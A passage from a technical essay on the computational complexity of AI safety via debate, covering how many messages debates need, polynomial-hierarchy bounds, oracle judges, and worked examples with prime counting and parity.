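For the lower bound, the judge can ignore Bob's message in the first exchange, Alice's in the second, and so on. This leaves k alternating messages, starting with Alice's, so k exchanges can decide every problem in ΣkP. If the judge instead starts by ignoring Alice's message, k exchanges can decide every problem in ΠkP.

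For the upper bound, let Bob read Alice's message in each exchange before he writes his own. If Alice had a winning plan, she still wins, because it already covered anything Bob could send. If Bob had one, he can follow it and ignore the extra information. The winner is the same, but the debate now has 2k alternating messages opened by Alice, which puts the problem in Σ2kP. Letting Alice read first puts it in Π2kP too. In short:

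ΣkP ∪ ΠkP ⊆ k simultaneous exchanges ⊆ Σ2kP ∩ Π2kP.

Russell and Sundaram prove these upper and lower bounds for a stricter format, in which one side must also have an unbeatable message in every later exchange, whatever happened in the earlier ones. They also raise the lower bound to P with a ΣkP oracle.

In the stricter format, combining Russell and Sundaram's results with Cai's theorem also lowers the upper bound. Cai's randomized algorithm can replace the last exchange. Russell and Sundaram show that a randomized judge who rarely errs adds no power to a simultaneous exchange, so this leaves k − 1 exchanges before a deterministic judge with an NP oracle. Cai's argument also works for a judge with an oracle, so it can remove the remaining exchanges one by one, raising the oracle by one level each time. The result is ZPP with a ΣkP oracle, which lies inside level k + 1 of the polynomial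 hierarchy.

Three simultaneous exchanges therefore lie between levels three and four, compared with level six for the same six statements made in turn.

### When the best play is random

In many simultaneous games, neither side has an unbeatable message. In the two-variable game, each player's best strategy is to toss a coin, which gives each a 50% chance of winning. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every game of this kind has a value, which here is the probability that Alice wins when both sides randomise optimally.

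*On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, by Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, studies zero-sum games in which a circuit describes the table of outcomes, as it would for a judge reading long messages. It proves that estimating the value of such a game to within a fixed margin is complete for the promise version of S2P. The promise is that the value is clearly on one side of a threshold. For example, Alice's chance of winning might be guaranteed to be either at least 70% or at most 30%.

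Random play adds no power in that case because a short list of messages can replace it. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* (Lipton and Young, 2002) shows that a player can do almost as well as possible by picking at random from such a list. For 100-bit messages, a list of 3,466 is enough to come within ten percentage points of the optimum. So each debater can submit a whole list, and the judge can compute Alice's average result over all of the about 12 million pairs. One side now has an unbeatable list, and the game meets the conditions for S2P again.

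Without a clear margin, the problem is much harder. Fortnow and colleagues show that computing the exact value is EXP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Actual debates couldn't use this precision. If Alice's chance of winning were 50.0001%, it would take about a trillion debates to tell that she was ahead.

The upper bound for k exchanges also needs a new argument when play is random. The proof lets Bob read Alice's message before replying, which does no harm if her message is unbeatable. But choosing a message at random protects her only if Bob can't see her choice before he replies.

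### Questions the judge asks in private

So far, both debaters have been able to read everything once each exchange is over. Suppose instead that the judge privately sends each debater a random question, writing both questions before reading either answer, and gets one answer from each. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved in 1997 that this format can decide every problem in PSPACE, a result recorded in the *RG(2)* entry of Complexity Zoo, an online catalogue of complexity classes. The format can't decide any problem outside PSPACE.

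When the judge hides its questions, a debate with four messages (two questions and two answers) can settle every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. Four public messages that alternate between the debaters reach only Σ4P if the judge is deterministic. Counting alternations therefore gives the level of the hierarchy that a public debate reaches, but this method fails when the judge's questions are hidden.

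Secrecy also matters in longer exchanges. Complexity Zoo's *RG* records that debates with polynomially many rounds reach EXP if the judge can hide information from the debaters, but only PSPACE if the judge's random choices are public. Little is known about debates with a fixed number of private messages beyond one question and one answer for each debater.

The Feige–Kilian result, like the PSPACE result for a single prover, may fail when the computation under review depends on human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that its proof uses algebraic techniques that don't carry over to computations with an oracle.

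## Any fixed number of messages: whether each extra one adds power

When Alice and Bob take turns in public before a deterministic judge, a longer debate can settle everything a shorter one can, because the judge can ignore the extra messages. Most complexity theorists believe that a longer debate can also settle more, but this is an open question at every length, because nobody has proved that any two levels of the polynomial hierarchy differ. Nobody has even proved that P differs from PSPACE, so a polynomial-time judge might be able to answer alone every question that the longest debate can settle.

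Each level of the hierarchy has a complete problem, so the question reduces to one problem per level. In the formula game, Alice (∃) and Bob (∀) take turns setting blocks of variables, and Alice goes first. Deciding whether she has a winning strategy in the game with k blocks is complete for ΣkP. A formula of polynomial size can describe the run of any polynomial-time judge, so this game can encode any k-message debate that Alice opens. If k messages were enough to settle the game with k + 1 blocks, the extra message would never help. Proving that it does help would require showing that no k-message debate, with any polynomial-time judge, can settle that game.

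Such impossibility proofs are rare. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November 2026. Theorists have seen this conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The conjecture is that circuits that can only add and multiply need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products that differs from the determinant only in its signs. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the proof checker Lean has verified Anthropic's formal version, but no human mathematician has checked the proof, according to Anthropic's documentation. The paper leaves P versus NP open, so even if the proof is right, it doesn't separate any two levels of the hierarchy.

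### One superfluous message makes all later ones superfluous

Suppose that for some k, debates of k messages settle the same problems whether Alice or Bob speaks first, so that ΣkP = ΠkP. Then longer debates of any fixed length can't settle any additional problems. To see why, consider any problem that a debate of k + 1 messages settles when Alice speaks first.

1. Alice sends her opening, x. The rest is a debate of k messages, opened by Bob, about a larger question made up of the original question q and x.
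2. By assumption, a debate of k messages opened by Alice, perhaps before a different judge, settles the same larger question. Use it in place of the rest of the original debate.
3. Alice now sends two messages in a row, x and the opening of the new debate. They merge into one.
4. The whole debate now has k messages instead of k + 1.

For k = 2, the formula ∃x ∀y ∃z. H(q, x, y, z) becomes ∃x ∃u ∀v. H′(q, x, u, v), whose first two quantifiers merge. The messages stay within the polynomial limit because x is at most polynomially longer than q, and the length of the new debate is polynomial in the lengths of q and x.

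Swapping "yes" and "no" gives the same result for debates that Bob opens. So it makes no difference who opens a debate of k + 1 messages either. Repeating the argument removes message k + 2, then message k + 3, and so on.

The converse also holds. Any debate of k messages that Bob opens can be turned into a debate of k + 1 messages that Alice opens, by having her first send a message that the judge ignores. So if message k + 1 adds no power to debates that Alice opens, k messages with Alice first can settle every problem that k messages with Bob first can. Swapping "yes" and "no" again shows that the two kinds of debate are equally strong. The hierarchy therefore either keeps growing forever or stops permanently at some level.

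If NP and coNP were equal, every true claim that no rule in a family produces a given labelling would have a short proof. In the two-message game about labelled points, Alice could attach this proof to her labelling, and the judge wouldn't need Bob. The three-message game for VC dimension would also shrink to one message. So a critic adds power in principle only if some true claims of this kind have no short proof.

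This argument works for any fixed number of messages, but it fails when the number grows with the question. Each rewriting can make the messages longer. If each one squares their length, ten rewritings turn a length of n into n¹⁰²⁴, which is still polynomial. But a debate with n messages might need about n rewritings, which would make the length grow faster than any polynomial. A collapse of the hierarchy therefore wouldn't by itself mean that a fixed number of messages could settle every problem in PSPACE.

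### What P = NP or PH = PSPACE would mean

If P = NP, the judge doesn't need a debate of any fixed length k. Before the last message, the outcome depends on whether the debater whose turn it is has a message that makes the judge rule in their favour. This is an NP question, so the judge could answer it alone and skip the message. The message before it then becomes the last one, and the judge can skip that too. Repeating this k times removes every message, so the whole polynomial hierarchy collapses to P.

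P ≠ NP is much weaker than the assumption that all the levels differ. It implies that one message is more powerful than none, but NP could still equal coNP, in which case a critique and a rebuttal would add no power beyond a single message.

PH = PSPACE would also make the hierarchy collapse. PSPACE has a complete problem, the formula game with no fixed limit on the number of blocks. If PH and PSPACE were equal, this problem would be in some level k. Every other problem in PSPACE translates into it, so debates with k messages could decide everything that debates with polynomially many messages can. Therefore, if all the levels differ, no fixed length can match debates whose length grows with the question.

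If NP problems had polynomial-size circuits, a single simultaneous exchange could settle the whole hierarchy. Hirsch and Volkovich (2026), in *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse*, prove that the collapse would go further. Given only the length of a question, an algorithm with access to an oracle could write a short note that a separate test could certify. A polynomial-time judge could then use the note to answer every question of that length in a given problem without hearing a debate. Most theorists take results like this as a reason to doubt that such circuits exist.

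### Judges who consult an oracle

Nobody has been able to separate the levels for ordinary judges, but theorists have separated them for judges who can query an oracle, as judges do in recent debate theory. Li and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the debaters access to the same oracle. A query by the judge represents asking an actual person, while a query by a debater represents the model predicting what people would say, based on what it learned in training.

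A question can depend on far more human judgements than anyone could collect. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns making k choices in a plan, each a string of 100 bits, and a person can tell whether any complete sequence of choices ends well. The question is whether Alice can ensure a good ending whatever Bob chooses. A debate with k messages settles this with a single human judgement, because the debaters make the choices and the judge asks a person about the resulting sequence. If the debaters have only k − 1 messages and use them the same way, the last choice is still open, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to make it. The judge can't ask about all of them, but the debaters might conceivably have a cleverer way to use their messages.

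To rule this out, theorists turn debates into circuits whose inputs are the oracle's N answers. Each of Alice's turns becomes a layer of OR gates, with one branch for every message she could send, and each of Bob's becomes a layer of AND gates. The judge adds only small gates at the bottom, because it can query only a few answers. So a debate with k messages becomes a circuit with about k layers. Its size is at most 2 to a power of log N, far smaller than 2 to a power of N. To show that k − 1 messages are too few, it is enough to find a function that a small circuit with k layers can compute but that needs a much larger circuit with k − 1 layers.

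*An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (Rossman, Servedio and Tan, 2015) traces how this was done. In 1983, Michael Sipser proposed suitable functions, computed by trees of alternating AND and OR gates like the game above, but his lower bound on circuit size was too weak. Andrew Yao claimed a strong enough bound in 1985, and Johan Håstad gave the first proof in 1986, showing that circuits with one fewer layer need size exponential in a power of N to compute the same functions. This gives an oracle relative to which each extra message adds power, at every level of the hierarchy. Earlier work had reached only the lowest levels.

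Håstad's theorem shows that some oracle separates the levels, but such oracles could be rare. Rossman and colleagues proved that a random oracle, whose answers are independent coin tosses, separates all the levels with probability 1. To do this, they had to show that circuits with too few layers do badly on random oracle answers, rather than just fail on some set of answers. They proved that any such circuit of less than exponential size, in the sense of Håstad's bound, agrees with a suitable tree on barely more than half of all possible inputs.

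Both proofs fix most of the inputs in stages. Each stage removes one layer from the shallow circuit and one from the tree. Because the tree starts with more layers, it still depends on many inputs when the circuit has become almost trivial. Håstad tailored the random values to the tree, so together they didn't look like a uniformly random input, and he couldn't draw conclusions about typical oracles. Rossman and colleagues solved this by also merging groups of inputs into single new variables, which kept the rest of the tree intact while making the values uniformly random overall.

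These results rule out a general method of shortening debates. A proof that assumes only that the judge and debaters can query human judgement must work for every oracle, including Håstad's. So no such proof can show that debates with k messages can solve every problem that debates with k + 1 messages can.

### What an oracle can't tell us about a person

A separation relative to an oracle doesn't show that an extra message helps a particular judge. A random oracle's answers have no pattern, whereas someone who accepts one clause of a contract will probably accept another that says nearly the same thing. If a polynomial-time algorithm could predict a person's judgements, the oracle would add nothing, and we would be back to the unsolved question of whether the levels differ without an oracle. If the oracle answered every PSPACE question correctly, all the levels would coincide relative to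 it, and debate would be pointless because the judge could ask the oracle directly. Nobody has a mathematical description of human judgement precise enough to determine whether the levels differ relative to it.

Random oracles can also be a poor guide to ordinary computation. For example, the single-prover result for PSPACE can fail when a computation consults a black box. In a 1994 paper that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, Chang and co-authors prove that it fails even for a random oracle.

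The one firm link between random oracles and the ordinary hierarchy is Ronald Book's proof that if the hierarchy collapsed relative to a random oracle, it would also collapse without one. Rossman and colleagues have shown that it doesn't collapse relative to a random oracle. This rules out one way of proving that the ordinary hierarchy collapses, but it doesn't prove that its levels differ.

An oracle is also never wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that oracle models treat people's judgements as correct by definition, while a real person may make mistakes when carrying out a check. Their own guarantees therefore also need an estimate of how often people make these mistakes.

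Recent work on debate mostly uses the oracle to study how many human judgements a debate needs, rather than which level it reaches. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* mainly studies problems where every "yes" has a proof that the judge could check with enough human judgements. These are first-level problems relative to the oracle. One message would be enough if people had time to make every judgement in the proof, and the debate is meant to save them that time.

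### Rough counts and exact counts

A small change to a counting question can apparently make it too hard for a debate of any fixed length. The judge may be able to check whether any given string belongs to a set, such as the satisfying assignments of a formula, even though the set may be far too large to list. Debaters can settle the set's approximate size in a few messages, but settling its exact size seems to require more messages as the question gets longer.

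*Characterizing Quantum Supremacy in Near-Term Devices* (2016) outlines Larry Stockmeyer's method for estimating the size of a set, which uses random hash functions to map long strings to shorter ones of m bits. At least one member very probably maps to a string of m zeros if the set has many more than 2ᵐ members, and probably none does if it has far fewer. An NP oracle can determine whether such a member exists, and trying different values of m gives an estimate. *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (2023) describes how the method works in practice, with a program for solving logical formulas in place of the oracle.

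Hash functions also give a two-message debate that needs no coin tosses. To argue that a set is small, Alice sends 40 hash functions, each with 40-bit outputs, and claims that for every member of the set, at least one function gives a value that no other member shares. Bob can refute her by naming one member and, for each of the 40 functions, another member with the same value. The judge checks that these strings belong to the set and that the values match.

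- If the set has more than about 44 trillion members, Bob wins. Each function has only 2⁴⁰ possible values, so it can give at most 2⁴⁰ members a value of their own, and 40 functions can cover at most 44 trillion members.
- If the set has at most 2³⁹ members, about 550 billion, Alice wins. A random function makes any given member share its value with probability at most 1/2. The chance that all 40 functions fail for that member is at most 1 in 2⁴⁰, so on average fewer than one member is left uncovered. Some choice of functions must therefore cover them all.

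When the number of members is between 550 billion and 44 trillion, either side may win. The debaters can narrow this gap by arguing about lists of 100 members instead of single members. The number of lists is the number of members raised to the power of 100, so even a large error in the number of lists means only a small error in the number of members. With 4,000 functions, the gap shrinks to less than 10%.

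Estimating the size from scratch takes several such comparisons. *Sampling and the complexity of nature* (2020) places approximate counting within the third level of the hierarchy, so three messages are enough. Hirsch and Volkovich prove that a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for approximate counting can answer every question that debaters can settle in one simultaneous exchange.

Exact counts would be far more powerful. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for exact counts can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, whatever its level. Suppose some fixed number of messages, k, were enough to settle whether a set has exactly a given number of members. Debaters could then settle any problem in the hierarchy in k messages:

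1. Alice's first message lists every count that Toda's algorithm would ask for.
2. She and Bob debate all of these counts at once, with each message containing a part for every count.
3. The judge rules for Alice only if she wins all of these debates and the algorithm, run with her counts, answers "yes".

If Alice lies about any count, Bob wins the debate about that count. The whole hierarchy would therefore collapse to level k. *Computational Complexity of Some Quantum Theories in 1+1 Dimensions* (2015) makes the same kind of argument for a specific class. A randomised algorithm with an NP oracle is enough for approximate counting. If it were also enough for exact counting, the hierarchy would collapse to its third level.

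So unless the hierarchy collapses, debates about exact counts have to get longer as the question grows, as the 2018 paper's debate about the number of primes does. Irving and colleagues also describe the class of counting problems as strictly smaller than PSPACE, but nobody has proved this.

*Sampling and the complexity of nature* points out that estimating the difference between two counts is as hard as computing it exactly. Even a rough estimate has to show which count is larger, so comparing an unknown set with sets of known size would reveal its exact size. Suppose a plan either succeeds or fails in each of exponentially many scenarios. A short debate can settle roughly how many successes there are. But if successes and failures nearly balance, no fixed number of messages can always settle which are more common, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

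### Why a finite test set has no level

A level describes a family of questions that grow without limit, so a finite set of questions has no level of its own. For example, an algorithm that stores the correct answers to 500 yes-or-no benchmark questions can settle them all without hearing any messages, in time bounded by a constant. The same is true of any finite set of questions, so every such set is in P, however hard the questions are for people. The definition requires only that such an algorithm exists, even if nobody knows the answers needed to write it.

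The same goes for a single very hard question. Whether White can force a win in standard chess has a fixed answer, so an algorithm that prints that answer solves it. Only a version of the question that covers boards of every size can have a level in the hierarchy. Likewise, the result that VC dimension is Σ3P-complete covers circuits of every size, so it doesn't assign a level to the question of whether one particular circuit's family shatters five points.

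If level k + 1 is larger than level k, then every judge of k-message debates errs on infinitely many instances of any complete problem for level k + 1, even under optimal play. If there were only finitely many errors, a stored table of corrections could fix them. But the theory sets no limit on the size of the first such instance, which could be larger than anything people will ever ask. A collapse might also be useless in practice, if the shorter debates needed messages of length n¹⁰⁰. Testing whether a third message helps therefore can't show whether the hierarchy collapses.

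Testing the theory's prediction requires a family of questions that can be made larger, such as the formula game with more and more variables. Experimenters could then compare how well debates with k and k + 1 messages work as the questions grow, though any trend they found would cover only finitely many sizes.

Other measures do apply to questions of one fixed size. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge has to read, from the question and the debate combined, to reach the right verdict. If the answer depends on all 1,024 bits of a question, the judge has to read at least 10 bits in total. If a circuit with about a million gates can compute the answer, 23 bits are enough. The measure counts only the bits the judge reads, however many messages the debaters exchange.

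## Polynomially many messages, and what longer messages can replace

When the number of messages can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debates can settle every problem in PSPACE and nothing outside it. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. To settle a PSPACE problem, the debaters cut a long computation in half, pick the half they disagree about, and repeat until only one step is left. Longer messages let them cut the computation into more pieces at a time and so use fewer messages, but there are limits to how many they can save.

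### Searching a debate one transcript at a time

A debate with 1,000 messages of 1,000 bits each has 2^1,000,000 possible transcripts. That is far too many to store, but an algorithm can work out who wins by checking them one at a time. It fills in a message for Alice, a reply for Bob, and so on to the end, and then runs the judge. Next, it tries another last message, reusing the same memory. Once it has tried every possible last message, it has determined who wins from that position. It can then erase the last message, change the one before it, and start again from there.

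At any moment, the algorithm stores one transcript and, for each message, whether the debater choosing it has found a winning option yet. That takes about a million bits, plus whatever memory the judge needs. The search would take longer than the universe will last, but PSPACE limits only memory. *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* (Wehar, 2025) cites the general theorem that an ordinary algorithm with memory proportional to t can decide anything an alternating Turing machine decides in t steps.

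### Disputing a long computation by halves

Any problem in PSPACE can be solved by an algorithm whose whole state, including its place in the program, fits in S bits, where S is polynomial in the size of the question. The algorithm therefore has at most 2ˢ possible states. If it returned to an earlier state, it would loop forever, so it must finish within 2ˢ steps. For S = 1,000, that could be about 10³⁰¹ steps. The judge could never run them all, but it can check any single step.

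Alice claims that the algorithm answers "yes", and the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice writes down the final state, which contains the answer "yes", and the state halfway through the computation.
2. Bob picks the half he considers wrong.
3. Alice writes down the state in the middle of that half, and Bob picks again.
4. After S halvings, a single step is left, and the judge carries it out.

If the true answer is "no", the algorithm never reaches Alice's final state. Whatever she writes for the halfway point, at least one half of her claim is false, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob picks a false half every time, so the judge is left with a false step. If the true answer is "yes", Alice writes down the real states, and Bob has no false step to find. The debate has 2S messages, which is 2,000 in the example.

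Irving and colleagues prove the theorem more briefly, by citing a textbook result that describes every PSPACE problem as a formula with alternating quantifiers. But they use halving to explain why debates can be short. In an argument of 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before, one side states the conclusion of the first half and the other chooses which half to discuss. Ten such halvings narrow the debate to a single step, so it doesn't need a message for every step.

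"AI safety via debate" compares debate with amplification, a related proposal in which a person splits a question into subquestions for copies of an AI system to answer, and the subquestions can themselves be split over further levels. Amplification also reaches PSPACE when the number of levels is polynomial, but debate can need less depth for small problems. For example, if the judge can compare any two holiday destinations, a debate finds the best of 1,000 in two messages, while amplification needs about ten levels. Debate is shorter here because Bob can name the one rival that matters, so the judge doesn't have to work through all of them as amplification does.

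### Counting primes

The 2018 paper's main example is counting the primes below 2ⁿ. Checking whether one number is prime takes polynomial time, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to check. The fastest algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly the square root of that many steps, which is still more than 10¹⁵⁰ for n = 1,000.

In the debate, Alice states the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range. The judge subtracts to get her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong, and Bob names a half whose count is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way.

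With n = 4, the range is 0 to 15, which contains six primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Her count for the lower half | What this leaves for the upper half | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15 |

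Alice has now claimed that 15 is prime. The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules for Bob. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but Bob would have steered her there instead. If she had said six and given correct counts throughout, the judge's test would have confirmed her claim whichever number Bob steered her towards.

The debate takes eight messages for 16 numbers (n = 4) and 2,000 messages for n = 1,000. The judge only has to do one subtraction per split and one primality test at the end. The halves must not overlap. If 7 belonged to both 0–7 and 7–15, Alice could count it twice, and the count for each half would still be correct.

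### Where halving breaks down

Halving requires Alice to write a complete state of the computation in one message. If the computation uses exponential memory, a state doesn't fit.

Random steps cause a different problem. Alice could claim to have simulated a million coin tosses that all came up heads. The overall result is absurd, but each toss is plausible by itself, so Bob can't win by pointing to any one of them. Irving and colleagues note that one could fix the random choices in advance as part of the question, which makes the simulation deterministic again. They doubt that real AI systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially if the simulated environment is chaotic. Bob can sometimes point to a quantity that drifts implausibly, but they don't expect every misleading simulation to contain such a clue, and they leave the problem open.

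A debate can also be too short for its question. The 2018 paper lists Go with a turn limit among the problems in PSPACE. The limit matters because, although professional games rarely last more than 400 moves, Tromp and Farnebäck constructed one with over 10⁴⁷. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who says that the question can't be settled in the time available, provided the debater can defend this claim. If the debate allows 100 moves and Alice says that the game will take longer, Bob tries to win within 100 moves while she tries to hold out. If he succeeds, he has shown that the limit was long enough.

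### The parity of a million bits

Halving uses many short messages. To see how far longer messages can replace them, suppose there are N = 2²⁰ bits (just over a million) and the judge can look up only one. Each bit might record a person's verdict on one document. Alice claims that the parity of the bits is odd, meaning that the number of 1s is odd.

A small version with 16 bits in four blocks shows how three messages can settle this:

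0110 1000 1101 0010

There are seven 1s, so Alice is right. She lists the parity of each block, using 1 for odd and 0 for even, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1. This list has an odd number of 1s, as her claim requires. Bob has to say that one of the entries is wrong. He says that the third block has even parity and, in the same message, claims that its four bits are 1100. Alice points to the last bit. The judge looks it up, finds a 1 where Bob wrote 0, and rules for her.

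If the last of the 16 bits were 1 instead of 0, there would be eight 1s and Alice's claim would be false. The true block parities would be 0, 1, 1, 0, but she needs a list with an odd number of 1s, so at least one entry must be wrong. If she writes 0, 1, 1, 1, Bob picks the fourth block and lists its real bits, 0011. Alice then has to find an error in a correct list, so she loses whichever bit she points to.

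In longer debates, Bob lists the parities of smaller blocks within the one he picked, Alice picks one of those and lists its parts, and so on. The last message only points to a bit. A debate with k messages therefore contains k − 1 lists, which together have to narrow N bits down to one, so each list needs N^(1/(k−1)) entries. For a million bits, this gives:

| Messages | Entries in each list | Entries in all lists |
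|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 5 | 32 | 128 |
| 6 | 16 | 80 |
| 11 | 4 | 40 |
| 21 | 2 | 40 |

The third message saves by far the most. Going from 11 messages to 21 shortens each list but doesn't reduce the total length, and the judge has to read every list to check that its parity matches the claim it is meant to support.

In the prime-counting debate, only Alice makes claims about the contents of a range, and Bob picks one. If the debaters did the same here with halves, they would need 40 messages instead of 21. This debate is shorter because Bob makes his choice and writes his own list in the same message. *Alternation-Trading Proofs, Linear Programming, and Lower Bounds* (2010) also uses the fact that neighbouring quantifier blocks of the same type merge into one.

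### Turning a debate into a circuit

A cleverer three-message debate might conceivably need lists of only 50 entries. To show that short lists can't keep working as N grows, theorists turn the debate into a circuit with one layer per message, as they do for judges with oracles.

In the three-message parity debate, the OR gate at the top has a branch for each list Alice could send. Each AND gate below it has a branch for each combination of a block Bob could pick and a list he could write, and each OR gate below those has a branch for each bit Alice could point to. Each of these last branches ends in the input bit or its opposite, whichever is 1 when the judge rules for her. The circuit outputs 1 exactly when Alice can win.

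If the k messages of a debate have L bits in total, there are at most 2ᴸ transcripts, so the circuit has at most roughly 2ᴸ gates. Proving that every k-layer circuit for parity is enormous therefore also proves that a k-message debate needs long messages to decide parity.

Circuits can be smaller than this count suggests because they can reuse parts that appear on several branches. According to *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026), a circuit with c + 1 layers can compute the parity of s bits with size s·2^(s^(1/c)), and its top gate can be either an AND or an OR. For 2²⁰ bits (about a million), the size is more than 10³¹⁴ with three layers, about 69 billion with six, and about four million with 21.

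### Håstad's lower bound

With two messages, Alice must send at least N − 1 bits to prove that the number of 1s is odd, so listing all the bits is essentially the best she can do. The circuit is an OR of ANDs, where each AND corresponds to one message from Alice. If an AND gate accepted some input but ignored one of its bits, flipping that bit would change the parity but not the gate's output, so the circuit would be wrong on one of the two inputs. Each AND gate that accepts any input must therefore check all N bits, so it accepts only one. There are 2^(N−1) inputs with an odd number of 1s, and Alice needs a different message for each, which takes at least N − 1 bits.

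For more layers, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, proved in the early 1980s that no polynomial-size circuit with a fixed number of layers computes parity. Wesonga (2026), in *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean*, traces how others then improved the bound. Yao's 1985 result for d layers corresponds to messages that grow at least as fast as N^(1/4ᵈ). For three layers, this is the 64th root of N, which is about 1.2 when N is a million. In 1986, Håstad raised this lower bound to N^(1/(d−1)), which is the square root of N for three layers. Håstad's bound matches the lists in the table, apart from a constant factor that may depend on d.

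Both this proof and the earlier ones rely on random restrictions, which fix most of the input bits at random and leave the rest free. Such a restriction makes a shallow circuit much simpler, because a single 0 input makes an AND gate output 0 and a single 1 input makes an OR gate output 1. Parity doesn't become simpler, because the restricted function is still the parity of the free bits or its negation.

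Håstad's switching lemma quantifies how much the circuit simplifies. Take an OR of ANDs in which each AND reads at most w bits, and leave a random fraction σ < 1/5 of the bits free. The probability that computing the remaining function takes more than t successive lookups is at most (10σw)ᵗ. With w = 10 and σ = 1/200, 10σw is 1/2, so the chance of needing more than 20 lookups is less than one in a million. A function that takes few lookups can also be written as an AND of ORs. If the layer above consists of AND gates, the two layers of ANDs merge, and the circuit loses a layer.

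This also explains the exponent in the bound. For the lemma to work on every part of the circuit at once, w must be about the logarithm of the circuit's size, which corresponds to message length. Each restriction then leaves about one bit in w free, ignoring constants. After d − 2 restrictions, two layers remain and about N/w^(d−2) bits stay free. By the argument for two layers, the remaining gates must read every free bit, so w must be at least N/w^(d−2), which gives w ≥ N^(1/(d−1)). Each restriction divides the number of free bits by about w, just as each list in the debate divides the disputed block by its number of entries.

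Håstad's theorem describes how message length must grow with the input. For large N, a three-message debate needs messages about twice as long when the input is four times as large. The theorem doesn't prove that a three-message debate about a million bits needs 1,024 entries. Wesonga used AI coding agents to write a version of the proof that the proof checker Lean can verify, with explicit constants. For three layers and a million bits, its formula guarantees only one gate, and the guarantee doesn't reach two until about 33 million bits. Wesonga doesn't claim that the constants are the best possible.

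The bound also depends on the judge being unable to read the whole input. If the question contained all N bits, a polynomial-time judge could count the 1s alone. If a short formula generated the bits, debaters might exploit its structure, so Håstad's bound would no longer apply. The bound does apply when the bits are answers from an oracle, and theorists use this to separate the polynomial hierarchy from PSPACE for judges who can query one.

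Irving and colleagues say that statistical questions, even about the mean of a large data set, need at least logarithmic depth. This is true if each message splits the data into a fixed number of subsets, such as two. If messages can contain longer lists, three messages can settle the sum of a million numbers, and therefore their mean. Alice states the sums of 1,024 blocks, Bob picks a block and lists its numbers, and Alice points to a number he got wrong. But the parity bound shows that, even with lists of polynomial length, some questions of this kind need more messages as the data set grows exponentially.

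### Computations of any length

The same method works for any deterministic computation. Alice lists states at regular intervals, and Bob picks a stretch whose end doesn't follow from its beginning. He gives the end state he claims is correct and lists states leading up to it. Alice then looks for a wrong stretch in his list. If the debate has k messages and the computation has T steps, each list needs about T^(1/(k−1)) states.

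Bob can do this only if the computation is deterministic. If each step allowed several choices, he might have to argue that no sequence of choices leads to Alice's final state, which he couldn't show by presenting one sequence of his own. In that case he can still pick a stretch for Alice to defend, but each split takes two messages.

Suppose the computation has T = 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. If each split halves the disputed stretch, the debate needs 1,024 splits. If each message can list 1,024 states, every split divides the stretch by 2¹⁰, and 103 splits are enough. Lists of a million states bring this down to 52, and lists of a billion to 35. To halve the number of splits, the debaters have to square the length of the lists. To finish in ten splits, they would need lists of more than 10³⁰ states.

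So if T is exponential in the size of the question and the lists have polynomial length, no fixed number of messages is enough for this method. With T = 2ⁿ and lists of n states, the debate needs about n/log n splits, which is fewer than n but grows without limit. Parity can be computed deterministically one bit at a time, so Håstad's bound rules out any better method that works for every oracle. Without an oracle, a better method could still exist, because nobody has proved that PH differs from PSPACE.

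When T is only polynomial, a fixed number of messages is enough. Wehar analyses a known proof that handles computations of nᵏ steps by having one side list n^α states at a time, which takes about 2k/α alternations. A computation of n³ steps with lists of √n states therefore takes about 12. If n is a million, the computation has 10¹⁸ steps, and each list of 1,000 states reduces the number of steps left to check by a factor of 1,000. This saving is easy to overlook in theory, because a polynomial-time judge could carry out all n³ steps itself, but it could determine whether a judge with a real time limit can settle the question at all.

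The judge can also do part of the work at the end. For a computation with a million steps, Alice can list 1,000 snapshots, Bob can pick a stretch between two of them, and the judge can run the 1,000 steps in that stretch. *Applying Practice to Theory* (2008) describes this square-root speed-up for computations that use little memory. Other splits are possible, and *Time-Space Lower Bounds for Simulating Proof Systems with Quantum and Randomized Verifiers* (2020) breaks a computation of nᵈ steps into nˣ pieces of n^(d−x) steps each.

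This trade between messages and judging time leads to a lower bound on ordinary algorithms that needs no unproved assumption. Suppose an algorithm using very little memory could decide whether a formula of size n has a satisfying assignment in nᶜ steps. It could then replace the last message of a debate, which would raise the judging time from t to tᶜ. Replacing both messages of a two-message debate would give a computation of about t^(c²) steps, which snapshots would turn back into a two-message debate with judging time t^(c²/2). If c were less than √2, this would be less than t, so every such debate could be sped up in a way that a theorem about alternating machines rules out. *Applying Practice to Theory* therefore concludes that no algorithm with so little memory can solve the problem in n^1.41 steps.

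### How little the judge has to read
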